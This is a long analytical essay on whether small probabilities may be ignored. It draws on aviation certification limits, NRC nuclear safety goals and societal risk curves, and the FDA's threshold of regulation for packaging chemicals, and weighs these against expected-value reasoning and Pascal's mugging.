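An aviation regulator sets policy for millions of flights, so the long-run argument for maximising expected value gives it a reason to count small probabilities. Over many similar gambles, the average result is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected value of one gamble, so the policy with the highest expected value is overwhelmingly likely to turn out best. A person making a single choice may lack this reason to count small probabilities.

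Kosonen describes a case where this argument fails. Satan offers to flip a biased coin for humanity every fifty years, up to 20 million times. Heads would create an astronomical number of happy planets, and tails would mean fifty years of excruciating pain for everyone on Earth. The chance that heads ever comes up is one in a googolplex, a number with a googol of zeros, but the number of planets is so large that accepting has the higher expected value every time. Refusing every time is still overwhelmingly likely to turn out best, because 20 million flips are far too few when the probability is that small.

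A risk of one in a million per flight hour would produce dozens of accidents a year across world aviation, so the long-run argument applies to aviation as a whole, but not to somebody who faces that risk once. This is a serious objection to the argument from regulatory practice, because we can infer little about a one-time choice from a threshold chosen for millions of repetitions.

In chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit lists ignoring small chances among the mistakes people make in moral arithmetic. He allows that it may be irrational to give any thought to a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but he thinks a nuclear engineer should certainly consider the same chance of killing a million people. He then supposes that each of many components in a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance, on any day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe.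 If engineers ignored every chance of that size, there would fairly soon be a catastrophe. A hundred reactors with a hundred such components each would run the risk 10,000 times a day. Over 100 days, they would run it a million times, and the chance of a catastrophe would be about 63%.

Repetition explains why the engineer must attend to the components, but it doesn't explain Parfit's first judgement, which concerns a single chance of killing a million people. In that case the engineer should pay attention because the expected loss is one whole life, a million times more than when one person is at risk. If tiny probabilities mattered only when they recurred, this engineer could ignore the danger if it would arise only once, and I doubt that many people would accept that.

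### Trip, lifetime or fleet

Greaves and MacAskill's point that wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical depends on how one divides up a risk. They put the risk of death at about one in a million for every 500 miles driven, or for every 35 miles cycled. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that wearing a belt is almost no sacrifice, so it doesn't show that people are willing to make large sacrifices for tiny probabilities.

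The essay also describes a problem for anyone who discounts small probabilities. At the quoted rate, the risk is one in a million for the 500-mile journey and 1 in 500 million for a single mile. A driver whose threshold lies between the two would wear a seat belt if they considered the journey as a whole, but would drive the entire distance without one if they decided afresh at the start of each mile.

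The essay follows Monton in answering that a discounter may assess the whole policy instead of each mile. It puts the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100. This doesn't fit the rate per mile very well, since driving 10,000 miles a year for sixty years would carry a total risk of about 1 in 830. Both figures are above even Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so a discounter can wear a seatbelt without being inconsistent.

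This answer lets discounters justify wearing a seatbelt, but they then need to say over what unit to total the risk, because that choice can determine whether they count the danger or ignore it. The choice makes no difference to someone who maximises expected value. The expected harm of 500 miles is 500 times the expected harm of one mile, and the total is the same however one divides the journey.

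A reader's comment on the essay suggests one way to choose the unit. Someone who talks themselves out of wearing a seatbelt today can use the same reasoning tomorrow, so they should consider how today's decision affects later ones. That makes a lifetime a natural unit for a driver. The argument doesn't obviously extend to what other people do, which matters when many people each make a tiny contribution to a common project.

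The natural unit for a regulator is larger, because a certification decision settles how a whole type of aircraft will fly for decades. The FAA's definition of "extremely improbable" refers to the total life of all aircraft of the type. Limiting the unit to one type is partly an administrative convenience. The FAA says that it has aimed for a probability so low that nobody would expect the failure on any airliner to which the standard applies, but that in practice it can assess only one type at a time.

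Suppose each aircraft flies 60,000 hours before it retires. A failure condition at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour then has a 0.3% chance of ever occurring in a fleet of 50, and a 45% chance in a fleet of 10,000. The FAA's decision affects whether a crash occurs somewhere in the fleet, and for a popular aircraft such a crash is not improbable. The hourly figure alone could therefore give the mistaken impression that the FAA was disregarding a one-in-a-billion possibility.

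### Lewis and the opposite conclusion

Lewis uses aviation practice to argue that one-in-a-million risks deserve attention. The main example is jet engine failure, which happens about once in 400,000 flight hours. Airliners have more than one engine and can land safely if one fails. Pilots practise engine failures in simulators, and before each flight they plan what to do if an engine fails during take-off. Lewis puts the risk of a fatal crash from engine failure comfortably below one in a million flights, and each of these precautions removes only part of that risk. A pilot who skipped the pre-flight planning would probably cope. Still, most people admire pilots for preparing and don't think they have fallen for Pascal's mugging. Lewis makes the same point about the engineers and inspectors who work to prevent building collapses, which happen perhaps once per million structure-years.

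The latest fatal crashes of this kind that Lewis could find happened in the 1990s. In a similar accident in November 2025, the left engine of a UPS cargo jet came off the wing during take-off from Louisville, and 14 people died, 11 of them outside the aircraft, according to Boeing. One such accident in the year's 33.1 million departures is still a rate far below Lewis's upper bound.

But pilots face this risk repeatedly. At the rate Lewis gives, a pilot who flies a twin-engined jet for 15,000 hours has about a 7% chance of an engine failure at some point, and an airline with hundreds of pilots should expect many failures. The airline is therefore training its pilots for something that will almost certainly happen. So repetition weakens Lewis's argument as well as the argument from regulators' cut-offs. If it means we can't apply an aviation threshold to a single choice, it also means we can't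 infer from pilots' diligence that a one-in-a-million chance would deserve attention if it came only once.

By Lewis's rough estimate, crossing a road without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million, but someone who did it once a day for seventy years would have a chance of about 18%. Lewis therefore suggests that worries about Pascal's mugging don't apply to a risk that reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up. This makes small probabilities harder to dismiss, because the test uses the largest reasonable total.

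Lewis also concedes that airlines may spend too much on safety. If so, the costs exceed the expected benefits, which one would discover by multiplying probabilities by stakes. This seems right to me, and it is the part of Lewis's argument that the objection from repetition doesn't undermine. People argue about whether a safety measure is worth its price, but hardly anyone argues that a crash is too improbable to include in the calculation. Lewis leaves open whether different rules apply at probabilities such as 10⁻⁶⁰.

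### Whether a one-off risk deserves less attention

A defender of the regulatory argument might argue that repetition supports their case. If regulators may ignore a risk that people will run millions of times, then surely one person may ignore a risk of the same size that arises only once. The regulator's policy will eventually lead to deaths, while the one person's choice will almost certainly do no harm.

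When the harm per event is the same, this is correct, but it doesn't require discounting. The expected loss from one hour's flying is about 78 million times smaller than that from a year's flying by all jets, so someone who maximises expected value would also be more relaxed about the single hour. The inference fails when the one-off event is much more harmful. If a failure condition at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour were present on every jet and killed 100 people whenever it occurred, the expected toll would be 7.8 deaths a year. A single one-in-a-billion chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive has an expected toll of about 8 deaths, so a regulator's tolerance of the first risk is no reason to regard the second as smaller.

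A defender who treats the second case as less important needs a reason why a one-off gamble should count for less than its expected value. In a passage that Rethink Priorities quotes, Monton says that maximising expected utility can lead a person to make a choice that will, with high probability, make their life go badly. Monton argues that because "one only lives once", a person has good reason to avoid such a choice even if it has the highest expected utility.

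Rethink Priorities illustrates the idea with a choice between a certain gain of 990 and a gamble that pays a million with probability 0.001 and otherwise loses 10. The gamble has a slightly higher expected value, 990.01, but someone who takes it once will almost certainly lose. Rethink Priorities argues that choosing the gamble would make sense for someone who could take it millions of times, because the rare wins would make up for the losses, but an advantage of 0.01 would take more than ten trillion rounds to show reliably. After a million rounds, the gamble's average payoff would typically still be about 30 above or below 990, so the chance that it had beaten the certain gain would be close to 50%. Even people who repeat their gambles very often may therefore lack a long-run reason to prefer the option with the marginally higher expected value.

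Monton's reason is a good reason to refuse to give the mugger your life savings, but it is much weaker when a precaution costs little. Someone who buys a smoke alarm and never has a fire has lost a little money, but their life has not gone badly as a result. Monton's rule still treats every probability below the threshold as zero, even when acting on it would cost little, so the rule goes further than his reason justifies.

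A life also contains thousands of different small gambles, and the long-run argument can apply to them together even if no two are alike, provided that none is large enough to outweigh the rest. A person who weighs each everyday risk by its expected harm will probably do better overall than one who ignores them all. Monton's reason is most persuasive for the remaining gambles, whose stakes are so large and probabilities so small that nothing else in the person's life could balance them.

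A regulator decides on behalf of millions of people over many years, and it has no single life of its own that could go badly. Monton's reason for ignoring tiny probabilities therefore doesn't apply to regulators, and their cut-offs can't be evidence that his reason is sound.

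## Nuclear safety goals and stricter limits for large accidents

A reactor accident could eventually kill many more people than a plane crash, so nuclear regulators have had to decide whether to require larger accidents to be less likely. If they lower their probability thresholds as the number of possible deaths rises, they are not following the simplest form of probability discounting, which uses a single threshold.

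### The 0.1% rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, traces how it chose them. The Commission wanted plants to pose "no significant additional risk" to people nearby, and a risk to society comparable to or less than that of other ways of generating electricity. To judge whether plants met these aims, it set two targets. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the plant should add at most 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer.

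Other accidents kill about 1 in 2,000 Americans a year. The limit for prompt death from a nuclear accident is one-thousandth of that, or about 1 in 2 million a year, and the limit for cancer death is about 1 in 500,000. Adler counts the prompt-death limit as a de minimis test, but the Commission did not claim that every risk above it was significant. It chose a ratio low enough that neighbours would have "no special concern" about living near a plant.

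Neither limit depends on how many people live nearby. In 1982 the Commission presented its two ratios as guidelines for both individual and societal risk, but in 1985 its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out that the cancer goal was really a limit on individual risk. A plant that just meets the cancer goal would cause an expected 0.002 cancer deaths a year among people within ten miles if 1,000 people lived there, and two a year if a million did.

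For routine decisions about particular plants, NRC staff use limits on events inside the reactor and on releases from it. The last column of the table shows what each limit would mean for a hundred reactors running for forty years, if every reactor were exactly at the limit.

| Event | Guideline per reactor-year | Chance of at least one in 4,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Severe core damage | 1 in 10,000 | 33% |
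| Large release before people nearby can evacuate | 1 in 100,000 | 4% |
| Any large release | 1 in 1 million | 0.4% |

The last two guidelines seem inconsistent, because a large early release is also a large release, yet its limit is looser. The Commission proposed the stricter limit in 1986 without defining "large". Staff tried for years to define the term, but found that limiting any large release to one in a million would be far stricter than the health goals required. They gave up in 1993. Four years later they proposed the limit of 1 in 100,000 for large early releases, because they estimated that a plant had to meet it to satisfy the goal for prompt death. They derived this limit from a tolerable total, as the British aviation authority did.

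The goals have not changed. The Commission rejected a revised version in 2001, and the NRC's *Commission Policy Statements*, a list updated in August 2026, still includes the 1986 statement. The rules around the goals have changed, however. A 2026 licensing rule for new reactors, known as Part 53, requires applicants to demonstrate safety using "comprehensive risk metrics", according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that officials changed a proposal about health objectives before finishing the rule. Applicants may propose their own metrics, and the NRC (2026) says in its replies to public comments that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough".

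### How limits fall as deaths rise

In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested judging reactors by the frequency of possible accidents together with the amount of radioactive iodine each would release. Later criteria of this kind usually count deaths. A societal risk criterion limits how often accidents killing at least N people may occur, and its usual form is

F(N) = C / Nᵃ

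Here F(N) is the highest permitted yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The constant C sets the overall strictness, and the exponent *a* determines how fast the limit falls as N rises.

If *a* is 1, F(N) × N equals C for every N, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. If *a* is 2, F(N) × N² equals C, so it must be a hundred times rarer. A fixed probability threshold corresponds to *a* = 0, which would permit accidents killing a million people as often as accidents killing one.

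Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts commonly draw a line with *a* = 1 through this single point, which gives C = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01. The Dutch criterion for hazardous installations is 10⁻³/N² a year, for accidents with at least ten deaths.

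| Deaths (N or more) | British point extended with *a* = 1 | Dutch criterion, *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

At a site exactly on the British line, accidents killing between 10 and 100 people have an expected toll of about 0.023 deaths a year. Accidents killing between 100 and 1,000 have the same expected toll, because they are rarer in proportion to their size. At a site on the Dutch line, the expected toll from the larger accidents is a tenth of that from the smaller ones.

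A regulator who uses *a* = 1 therefore gives large accidents roughly the weight that an expected-value maximiser would, and one who uses *a* = 2 gives them more. Both take improbable disasters more seriously than a regulator with a fixed threshold would. The Dutch regulator departs from expected value by giving large accidents more weight, whereas someone who discounts small probabilities would give improbable accidents less.

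In 1980 the NRC's advisers proposed a milder version of this extra weight. They would have raised the number of early deaths in each accident to the power of 1.2 before adding up the totals. One accident that killed 1,000 people would then have counted as much as about 4,000 accidents that killed one person each. The NRC left this weighting out of its final goals, so the American goals are much weaker evidence that regulators give large accidents special weight than the Dutch criterion is.

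Giving extra weight to large accidents can be consistent with maximising expected value. The Commission noted that a severe accident could erode public confidence in nuclear power, and it may also overwhelm hospitals or make a region uninhabitable. If an accident that kills 1,000 people does more than 1,000 times the harm of one that kills a single person, an expected-value maximiser who counts all the harm will also want it to be more than 1,000 times rarer.

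These lines can still give odd results, as Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued in 1997. Suppose the limit is again 0.01/N, and the only possible accident at one plant would kill exactly 100 people, with a frequency of 1.1 in 10,000 a year. The plant fails, although its expected toll is only 0.011 deaths a year. A second plant is just below the line for every number of deaths from 1 to 1,000. It passes with an expected toll of about 0.075, nearly seven times as high. A regulator who relied on the line alone would sometimes prefer the plant with the higher expected toll. Societal risk criteria are good evidence that regulators care about the size of accidents, but not a complete theory of how to choose between risks.

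### Intolerable is not the opposite of negligible

The argument from regulatory practice depends on regulators treating risks below some level as zero. The British figure for 50 deaths is instead a limit of tolerability, above which the authorities regard a risk as unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. An operator whose risk is slightly below the limit must still reduce it as far as reasonably practicable.

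The Health and Safety Executive treats risks of death to individual members of the public as intolerable above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million a year. Only the lower figure resembles a de minimis cut-off. Even below it, operators must take further precautions if these are reasonably practicable, although inspectors don't usually press them to do so.

In 1989 the Dutch government also set a negligible level for large accidents, at a hundredth of the tolerable level, or 10⁻⁵/N² a year for an accident that killed N people. It dropped the idea in the 1990s. Under this rule, an accident that killed 100 people counted as negligible below 1 in a billion a year, and one that killed 1,000 below 1 in 100 billion. So even this explicit cut-off for improbable disasters fell with the square of the number of deaths.

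The distinction matters when someone borrows a number from one of these criteria. The Dutch criterion permits at most a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an accident that kills 100 people. Someone who treated every yearly probability below one in a million as zero would ignore that risk. The criteria were made for industrial accidents, and applying them to the whole human population extends them beyond that purpose. But within their own range, they don't support using the same threshold however many people could die.

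The American goals are harder to classify. Under a trial version in 1983, staff were to do no further cost-benefit analysis once a plant met all the objectives, which would have made the goals a real cut-off. The Commission omitted that provision in 1986. It also said that meeting the goals did not excuse a plant from complying with the ordinary regulations. Under guidelines from 1995, staff still use core-damage figures to decide which proposed safety improvements deserve a full cost-benefit analysis. Some of the cancer programmes also use cut-offs for this kind of sorting.

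One proposal came close to probability discounting. In 1980 and 1981 two employees of General Atomic, a reactor company, argued that accidents with a frequency below one in a million per reactor-year were 99% certain never to happen in the whole American nuclear programme, and were therefore not expected to affect public health. They applied this argument regardless of how many people an accident would kill. But they were in effect ignoring a 1% chance over the life of the programme, and 1% is 20 trillion times Monton's threshold. The Commission did not adopt the proposal.

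### Zero release from buried waste

*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) observes that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero. The clearest example is *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983), which is probably the best evidence in nuclear law for the regulatory argument.

Federal law requires agencies to examine the environmental effects of their major decisions. The NRC drew up a table of the effects of producing nuclear fuel and disposing of the waste, so that it wouldn't have to repeat the same inquiry for every new reactor. For long-lived waste sealed in a deep repository, the NRC assumed that no radioactive material would ever escape. Nobody had built such a repository, and the NRC admitted that water might get in. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued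 that the assumption hid a real danger. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision without dissent.

Justice O'Connor's opinion gave several reasons.

- The Commission had considered the uncertainties and disclosed them. The law required it to take them into account, but did not dictate how much weight they should have.
- The table had a limited purpose. Officials used it to decide whether to license individual reactors, and they would examine the safety of an actual repository separately.
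- The zero was one entry in a table that overstated other effects. For example, the Commission assumed that all the volatile radioactive material in the spent fuel would escape before workers sealed the repository.
- The Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where judges should be at their most deferential.

The entry for buried waste does look like discounting, because the Commission thought that a release was possible but unlikely and entered zero. The third reason makes this less significant. The Commission also deliberately overestimated the gases released, so the zero was part of an approximation that it expected to be safe overall, and doesn't show that it thought improbable releases don't matter. An expected-value maximiser could make the same approximation, provided that the overestimate is at least as large as the omission. The Court did not establish that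 it was, and the comparison is difficult because the gases would escape early while a leak might happen thousands of years later.

The other reasons concern the law and the division of labour between courts and agencies. The judges held that a reasonable agency could make this assumption, and O'Connor stressed that it was not their task to say what they would have decided as commissioners. The ruling therefore supports the claim that an agency *may* round down in a particular calculation after disclosing the uncertainty. It doesn't show that including the small risk would have been a mistake, and the judges could defer to experts on the geology of salt beds without endorsing their decision theory.

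Phillips-Robins also gives reasons to doubt that officials are generally wise to neglect improbable disasters. People tend to ignore events they have never experienced. Those who pay to prevent a catastrophe get only a small part of the benefit, and voters seldom reward politicians for averting a disaster decades away. If these pressures explain the neglect, then an agency's decision to ignore a risk is poor evidence that ignoring it is reasonable. Phillips-Robins proposes telling agencies not to dismiss a risk purely because its probability is below an arbitrary threshold, and says that some agencies dismiss risks this way quite often.

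### Accidents judged "remote and speculative"

Environmental reviews have also left out some accidents entirely. In 1971 the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that reviews need not discuss the most severe class of reactor accidents. It acknowledged that the consequences could be severe, but argued that the probability was so small that the environmental risk was extremely low. This is partly an expected-value argument, since it multiplies severe consequences by a very small probability, but nobody had to do the calculation for a particular plant. In June 1980, a little over a year after Three Mile Island, the NRC abandoned the exclusion and told its staff to consider both the probabilities and the consequences of such accidents, including meltdowns.

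A narrower exclusion survived, under which agencies need not study effects that are "remote and speculative". For nuclear accidents, the NRC has treated low probability as the main test of this. In 2001 one of its licensing boards considered a plan to store more spent fuel at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina. The local county feared a chain of failures that would end with a fire in the storage pool. The board put the probability at about 2 in 10 million a year or less, judged the accident remote and speculative, and did not require a full environmental impact statement.

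This is closer to probability discounting than anything in the safety goals is. Once the board had decided how probable a fire was, the number of people it might kill no longer mattered. Deference to the agency doesn't explain the ruling, since the board was part of the agency and heard competing estimates from experts. Still, the ruling only decided whether the NRC had to write a further study. The pool remained subject to safety regulations designed to prevent such accidents.

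By contrast, from 1986 until the White House withdrew them in 2025, government-wide environmental regulations required agencies with incomplete information to consider catastrophic effects "even if their probability of occurrence is low", as long as credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. An agency could dismiss pure conjecture, but it could not ignore a possible catastrophe just because its probability was low.

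The NRC may soon rely more on frequency thresholds. Its July 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, follows a presidential order to concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". Draft guidance would sort the events that can start an accident mainly by how often they occur, and applicants could drop some as "non-credible". The NRC prefers this method partly because calculating the frequency of every complete accident sequence would usually require a full risk assessment. As in the waste case, another requirement adds caution, since applicants would still have to analyse an accident that releases a substantial amount of radioactive material from the fuel.

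The same proposal gives population size a larger role in choosing sites. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the NRC would still prefer thinly populated areas, but would allow reactors in denser ones if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it.

A frequency threshold can be reasonable for reactors even if expected value is the right standard, because a reactor can do only so much harm. Suppose a pool fire at Shearon Harris would kill 10,000 people. At a probability of 2 in 10 million a year, the expected toll is 0.002 deaths a year, and a regulator who knows that no accident at the plant could be much worse can safely use a fixed threshold as a shortcut. If an accident with the same probability would kill ten million people, the expected toll would be two deaths a year, and the regulator would miss a danger as serious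 as many that the NRC regulates by using the same shortcut.

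## The FDA exemption for trace packaging chemicals and the cost of analysis

Regulators use cut-offs both to judge hazards they have already studied, such as reactors, and to decide which hazards to study. Since 1995 the FDA has excused some packaging chemicals from its full safety review if they make up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet, partly to save effort. Everyone has limited time, so if saving effort is a good reason for a regulator to ignore small risks, it may be a good reason for other people too.

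### How the FDA chose 0.5 parts per billion

Under American law, a packaging chemical that migrates into food generally counts as a food additive and needs the FDA's approval. In 1977 the FDA prohibited drinks bottles made from acrylonitrile copolymer, a plastic, even though tests sensitive to 10 parts per billion had found no migration from the newest bottles. The manufacturers challenged the decision in *Monsanto Company v. Donald Kennedy* (1979). The D.C. Circuit observed that, in theory, the law could cover a single molecule, since any two substances in contact diffuse into each other. It held that the FDA may disregard migration too slight to raise any safety concern, if it gives its reasons.

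The Society of the Plastics Industry, the packaging companies' trade association, asked the FDA to exempt any packaging substance that did not show up in food-simulating liquids when tested at a sensitivity of 50 parts per billion, unless there was evidence of a significant risk. The FDA was reluctant to set any threshold without data showing that such traces were safe. According to Food Safety Magazine's *How FDA's Threshold of Regulation Program Works*, outside scientists suggested in 1987 that a practical threshold lay between 1 part per trillion and 5 parts per billion, a 5,000-fold range.

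The FDA's final rule, *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles* (1995), explains how the agency chose its threshold.

1. It took 477 chemicals known to cause cancer in animals and recorded the potency of each, measured by the daily dose that gives cancer to half the test animals.
2. It plotted the potencies on a logarithmic scale, where they formed a bell-shaped curve.
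3. From this curve it calculated that most of the 477 would pose a lifetime cancer risk below one in a million to someone who consumed them every day at 0.5 parts per billion.
4. It assumed that a person consumes 3 kilograms of food and drink a day, so 0.5 parts per billion comes to 1.5 micrograms.

The one-in-a-million risk level therefore helped to set the limit, but officials who apply the rule estimate a concentration and don't calculate anyone's chance of cancer. Step 3 refers to "most" of the chemicals because a few are much more potent. The FDA assumed that an untested chemical was very unlikely to be a carcinogen far more potent than a typical one, so to that extent the rule does leave out an improbable possibility.

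The table shows the agency's estimates of how much work the exemption saves.

| | Ordinary petition | Exemption request |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's review | 1 to 2 years | 3 to 4 months |
| Average preparation time | 2,600 hours | 68 hours, or 108 with laboratory work |
| Applicant's cost | $85,000 to $100,000 | $1,400 to $75,000 |

A chemical doesn't qualify for the exemption if it has caused cancer in people or animals, or if its structure gives reason to suspect that it might. It must also have no technical effect on the food and do no significant harm to the environment. Companies must ask the FDA for an exemption, and the agency may refuse, or withdraw the exemption later if new information raises doubts. A second route covers approved food additives that also appear in packaging, if the packaging adds no more than 1% of the acceptable daily intake. The exemption was still in force in June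 2026, under *Threshold of regulation for substances used in food-contact articles* in the Code of Federal Regulations.

The first condition is hard to reconcile with probability discounting. A known carcinogen can't qualify even if its calculated risk is one in a billion, because the statute bans carcinogenic additives at any dose, yet an untested chemical can qualify even though its risk might be close to one in a million. The FDA uses the threshold to decide how much to find out about a chemical it has no particular reason to suspect. European food-safety scientists take a similar view of a related threshold. *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) calls it a "pragmatic screening and prioritisation tool" and advises against using it when there is enough data for a proper risk assessment.

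### Adler's argument from bounded rationality

Adler argues that if anything justifies de minimis cut-offs, it is bounded rationality. The term usually refers to decision makers' limited time, information and computing power, but Adler doesn't count missing information. In the first half of the argument, Adler imagines an official who calculates instantly and at no cost, and who always does what morality requires. This official may not know whether a chemical causes cancer, but can assign a probability to every possibility. Adler asks whether such an official should use a cut-off under any of the main moral theories.

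On the view that officials should promote people's welfare, the expected value of an action depends on each possible outcome O in this way:

expected value = P(O) × V(O) + (1 − P(O)) × V(not O)

Here P(O) is the probability of outcome O if the official takes the action, V(O) is the expected welfare if O happens, and V(not O) is the expected welfare if it doesn't. As P(O) falls, V(O) gets proportionally less weight, but that weight never jumps to zero. A rule that ignored O below some threshold might nearly always give the same answer, but an official who can do the full calculation without spending time or money has no reason to use an approximation. The same reasoning applies to an official who cares only about health.

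Theories of individual rights look more promising as a defence of cut-offs, because a tiny risk may seem too small to wrong anybody. Adler replies with a case in which someone plays Russian roulette with you, for thrills, using a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If it explodes and kills you, this person has surely wronged you. Another defence is that if all drivers impose a similar small risk on one another, perhaps each has been compensated for it, so risks up to that level are permissible. Adler answers that what compensates drivers is the benefit of driving. If everyone faced the same small risk from a pointless activity, nobody would be compensated.

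Adler also considers theories that derive morality from an imaginary contract. Like the welfare-minded official, contractors who maximise their own expected utility would have no reason to use a cut-off. John Rawls's contractors choose the option with the best worst case. They give improbable disasters enormous weight, since any outcome with a probability above zero can be the worst case. Adler leaves open what altruistic contractors would choose, and what would happen if contractors chose general rules instead of particular actions.

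Someone who thinks we should ignore tiny probabilities can resist this half of the argument. Adler assumes that expected utility theory is the best account of choice under uncertainty, at least for people who judge actions by their consequences, and Monton's rule conflicts with that assumption. But the argument shows that a cut-off doesn't follow from caring about welfare, health or rights. Anyone who thinks an ideally rational official should use one has to defend it as a principle of rational choice.

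The second half concerns real officials, who have to simplify. A full description of one possible outcome would be a complete history of the universe, which nobody could store, let alone compare with all the others. A cut-off can help by reducing the number of outcomes or scientific models officials consider, or by sending only some hazards for full analysis. But saving effort is not enough to justify a shortcut, since tossing a coin or ignoring every cancer risk below 1 in 10 would save even more. Shortcuts can also fail less obviously, because many outcomes that are each improbable may be quite probable together. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, expects cut-offs to be helpful or harmless in most cases, but warns that the level of risk a policy actually ignores can differ greatly from its stated threshold.

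According to Adler, no workable method yet exists for telling good shortcuts from bad ones. The obvious method is to compare the expected value of using the shortcut with that of doing the full analysis, but this takes more work than the analysis the shortcut was meant to avoid. To find the expected value of the full analysis, an official has to know which policy it would recommend, and that requires doing it. Officials have no adviser with unlimited powers of calculation who could tell them which shortcut to use.

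Value-of-information theory can't solve this problem for someone who is trying to avoid the effort of calculating, because it requires a new expected-value calculation for every possible result of an experiment. The theory tells a decision maker whether to pay for an experiment before acting. For each possible result, they work out the best action and its expected value. They then weight these values by the probabilities of the results and compare the total with the value of acting now. This is useful when experiments are expensive and calculation is easy.

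Adler also considers that officials may not apply a test faithfully. They may favour the firms they regulate or their own agency's idea of the public good, and cost-benefit analysis is flexible enough to let them. A simple rule might restrain them better because compliance is easier to check, as with a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit. Adler doubts that a de minimis test has this advantage, because checking it means either interpreting a vague phrase or reviewing a risk assessment that experts can dispute. The FDA's rule partly avoids this objection, since a concentration is easier to check than a probability of cancer. Even so, the FDA kept the exemption decisions for itself, partly because qualified experts may disagree about how to estimate the concentration.

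Agencies may also have a legal motive for using cut-offs. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* points out that a cut-off lets an agency ignore trivial risks without openly trading safety against cost, which some laws forbid. An agency that adopts a cut-off for this reason may still believe that every probability matters, however small.

### When a review costs more than it could save

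Officials can sometimes tell that a shortcut is safe without doing the full analysis, because they can easily set an upper limit on what the analysis could achieve. If a review costs more than the largest expected loss it could reveal, they can skip it.

As an illustration, suppose that a full review of an untested packaging chemical costs $100,000, the top of the FDA's estimate for an applicant's petition, and that preventing a death is worth $6 million, the figure in Adler's polluter example. Suppose also that the chemical adds at most one in a million to anyone's lifetime risk of fatal cancer. The FDA assumed only that the risk is likely to be below that level.

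| People exposed | Expected deaths, at most | Largest expected loss | Compared with a $100,000 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.005 | $30,000 | smaller |
| 16,667 | 0.017 | $100,000 | equal |
| 340 million | 340 | $2.04 billion | 20,400 times larger |

With 5,000 people exposed, officials can skip the review without knowing whether the chemical is dangerous. The review would cost more than it could save even if the chemical were as dangerous as the assumption allows and the review prevented every death, so someone who maximises expected value would skip it too.

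When the whole nation is exposed, the ceiling on risk isn't enough to show that a review would cost more than it's worth. Ignoring the cost of finding a substitute, the review would be worth its price if it had more than about a 1 in 20,400 chance of identifying a chemical at the ceiling and keeping it off the market. The FDA's exemptions can cover packaging used across the country, so the saving to applicants doesn't justify them by itself. The FDA can add that an untested chemical may well not cause cancer and that its method deliberately overestimates risk, but these two points would have to reduce the expected loss by a factor of 20,400 to reverse the result. A better reason for the exemptions may be that a reviewer who spends a year on a harmless wrapper can't spend that year on something more dangerous. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* makes the similar point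 that agencies may lack the resources to deal with low-priority substances one by one.

Now suppose officials don't know how bad the hazard could be. Let *L* be the largest loss the review might prevent, *q* the probability of that loss, and *c* the cost of the review. Skipping the review is safe if *q* × *L* is less than *c*. If the chemical might kill all 5,000 people, *L* is $30 billion and *q* must be below 1 in 300,000. If a hazard might kill all eight billion people on Earth, *L* is $48 quadrillion and *q* must be below 1 in 480 billion. Showing that a probability is that low could easily take more work than the review. In Pascal's mugging, the stranger can always promise more, so *L* has no limit and no probability above zero is low enough.

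It doesn't follow that you should investigate the mugger, because a review is worth doing only if it could change your decision, and you have no way to check what happens in the Seventh Dimension. You also can't ignore the offer on the grounds that the calculation is too much work. Multiplying 1 in 100 quadrillion by a thousand quadrillion happy days takes a few seconds, and the difficulty is knowing what probability to use.

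### Leaving out improbable models

Risk analysts who average over rival models of how a poison acts commonly simplify by including only some of the models, which comes closer to ignoring the mugger than any of the numerical limits do. Infinitely many curves could relate dose to disease, and a reasonable analyst would give many of them some probability. Nobody can consider them all, so Adler concludes that this method inevitably excludes models below some level of probability. In practice, scholars who use it consider only a few models.

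This does resemble the mugging, because in both cases the probability is a degree of belief about how the world works, and people drop the possibility before calculating an expected value. Dropping it can matter. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, and on that model a chemical kills all 340 million of its consumers, the model accounts for 340 expected deaths, as many as in the last row of the table.

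However, an analyst who can't list every model hasn't judged each missing one negligible, because most never came to mind. The analyst can also reserve some probability for "none of the above" and make a rough guess at the harm, without assigning zero to everything off the list. And being unable to list every model is no reason to ignore one that somebody has already described, as the mugger has. Ignoring it requires some other reason, such as the lack of evidence for it.

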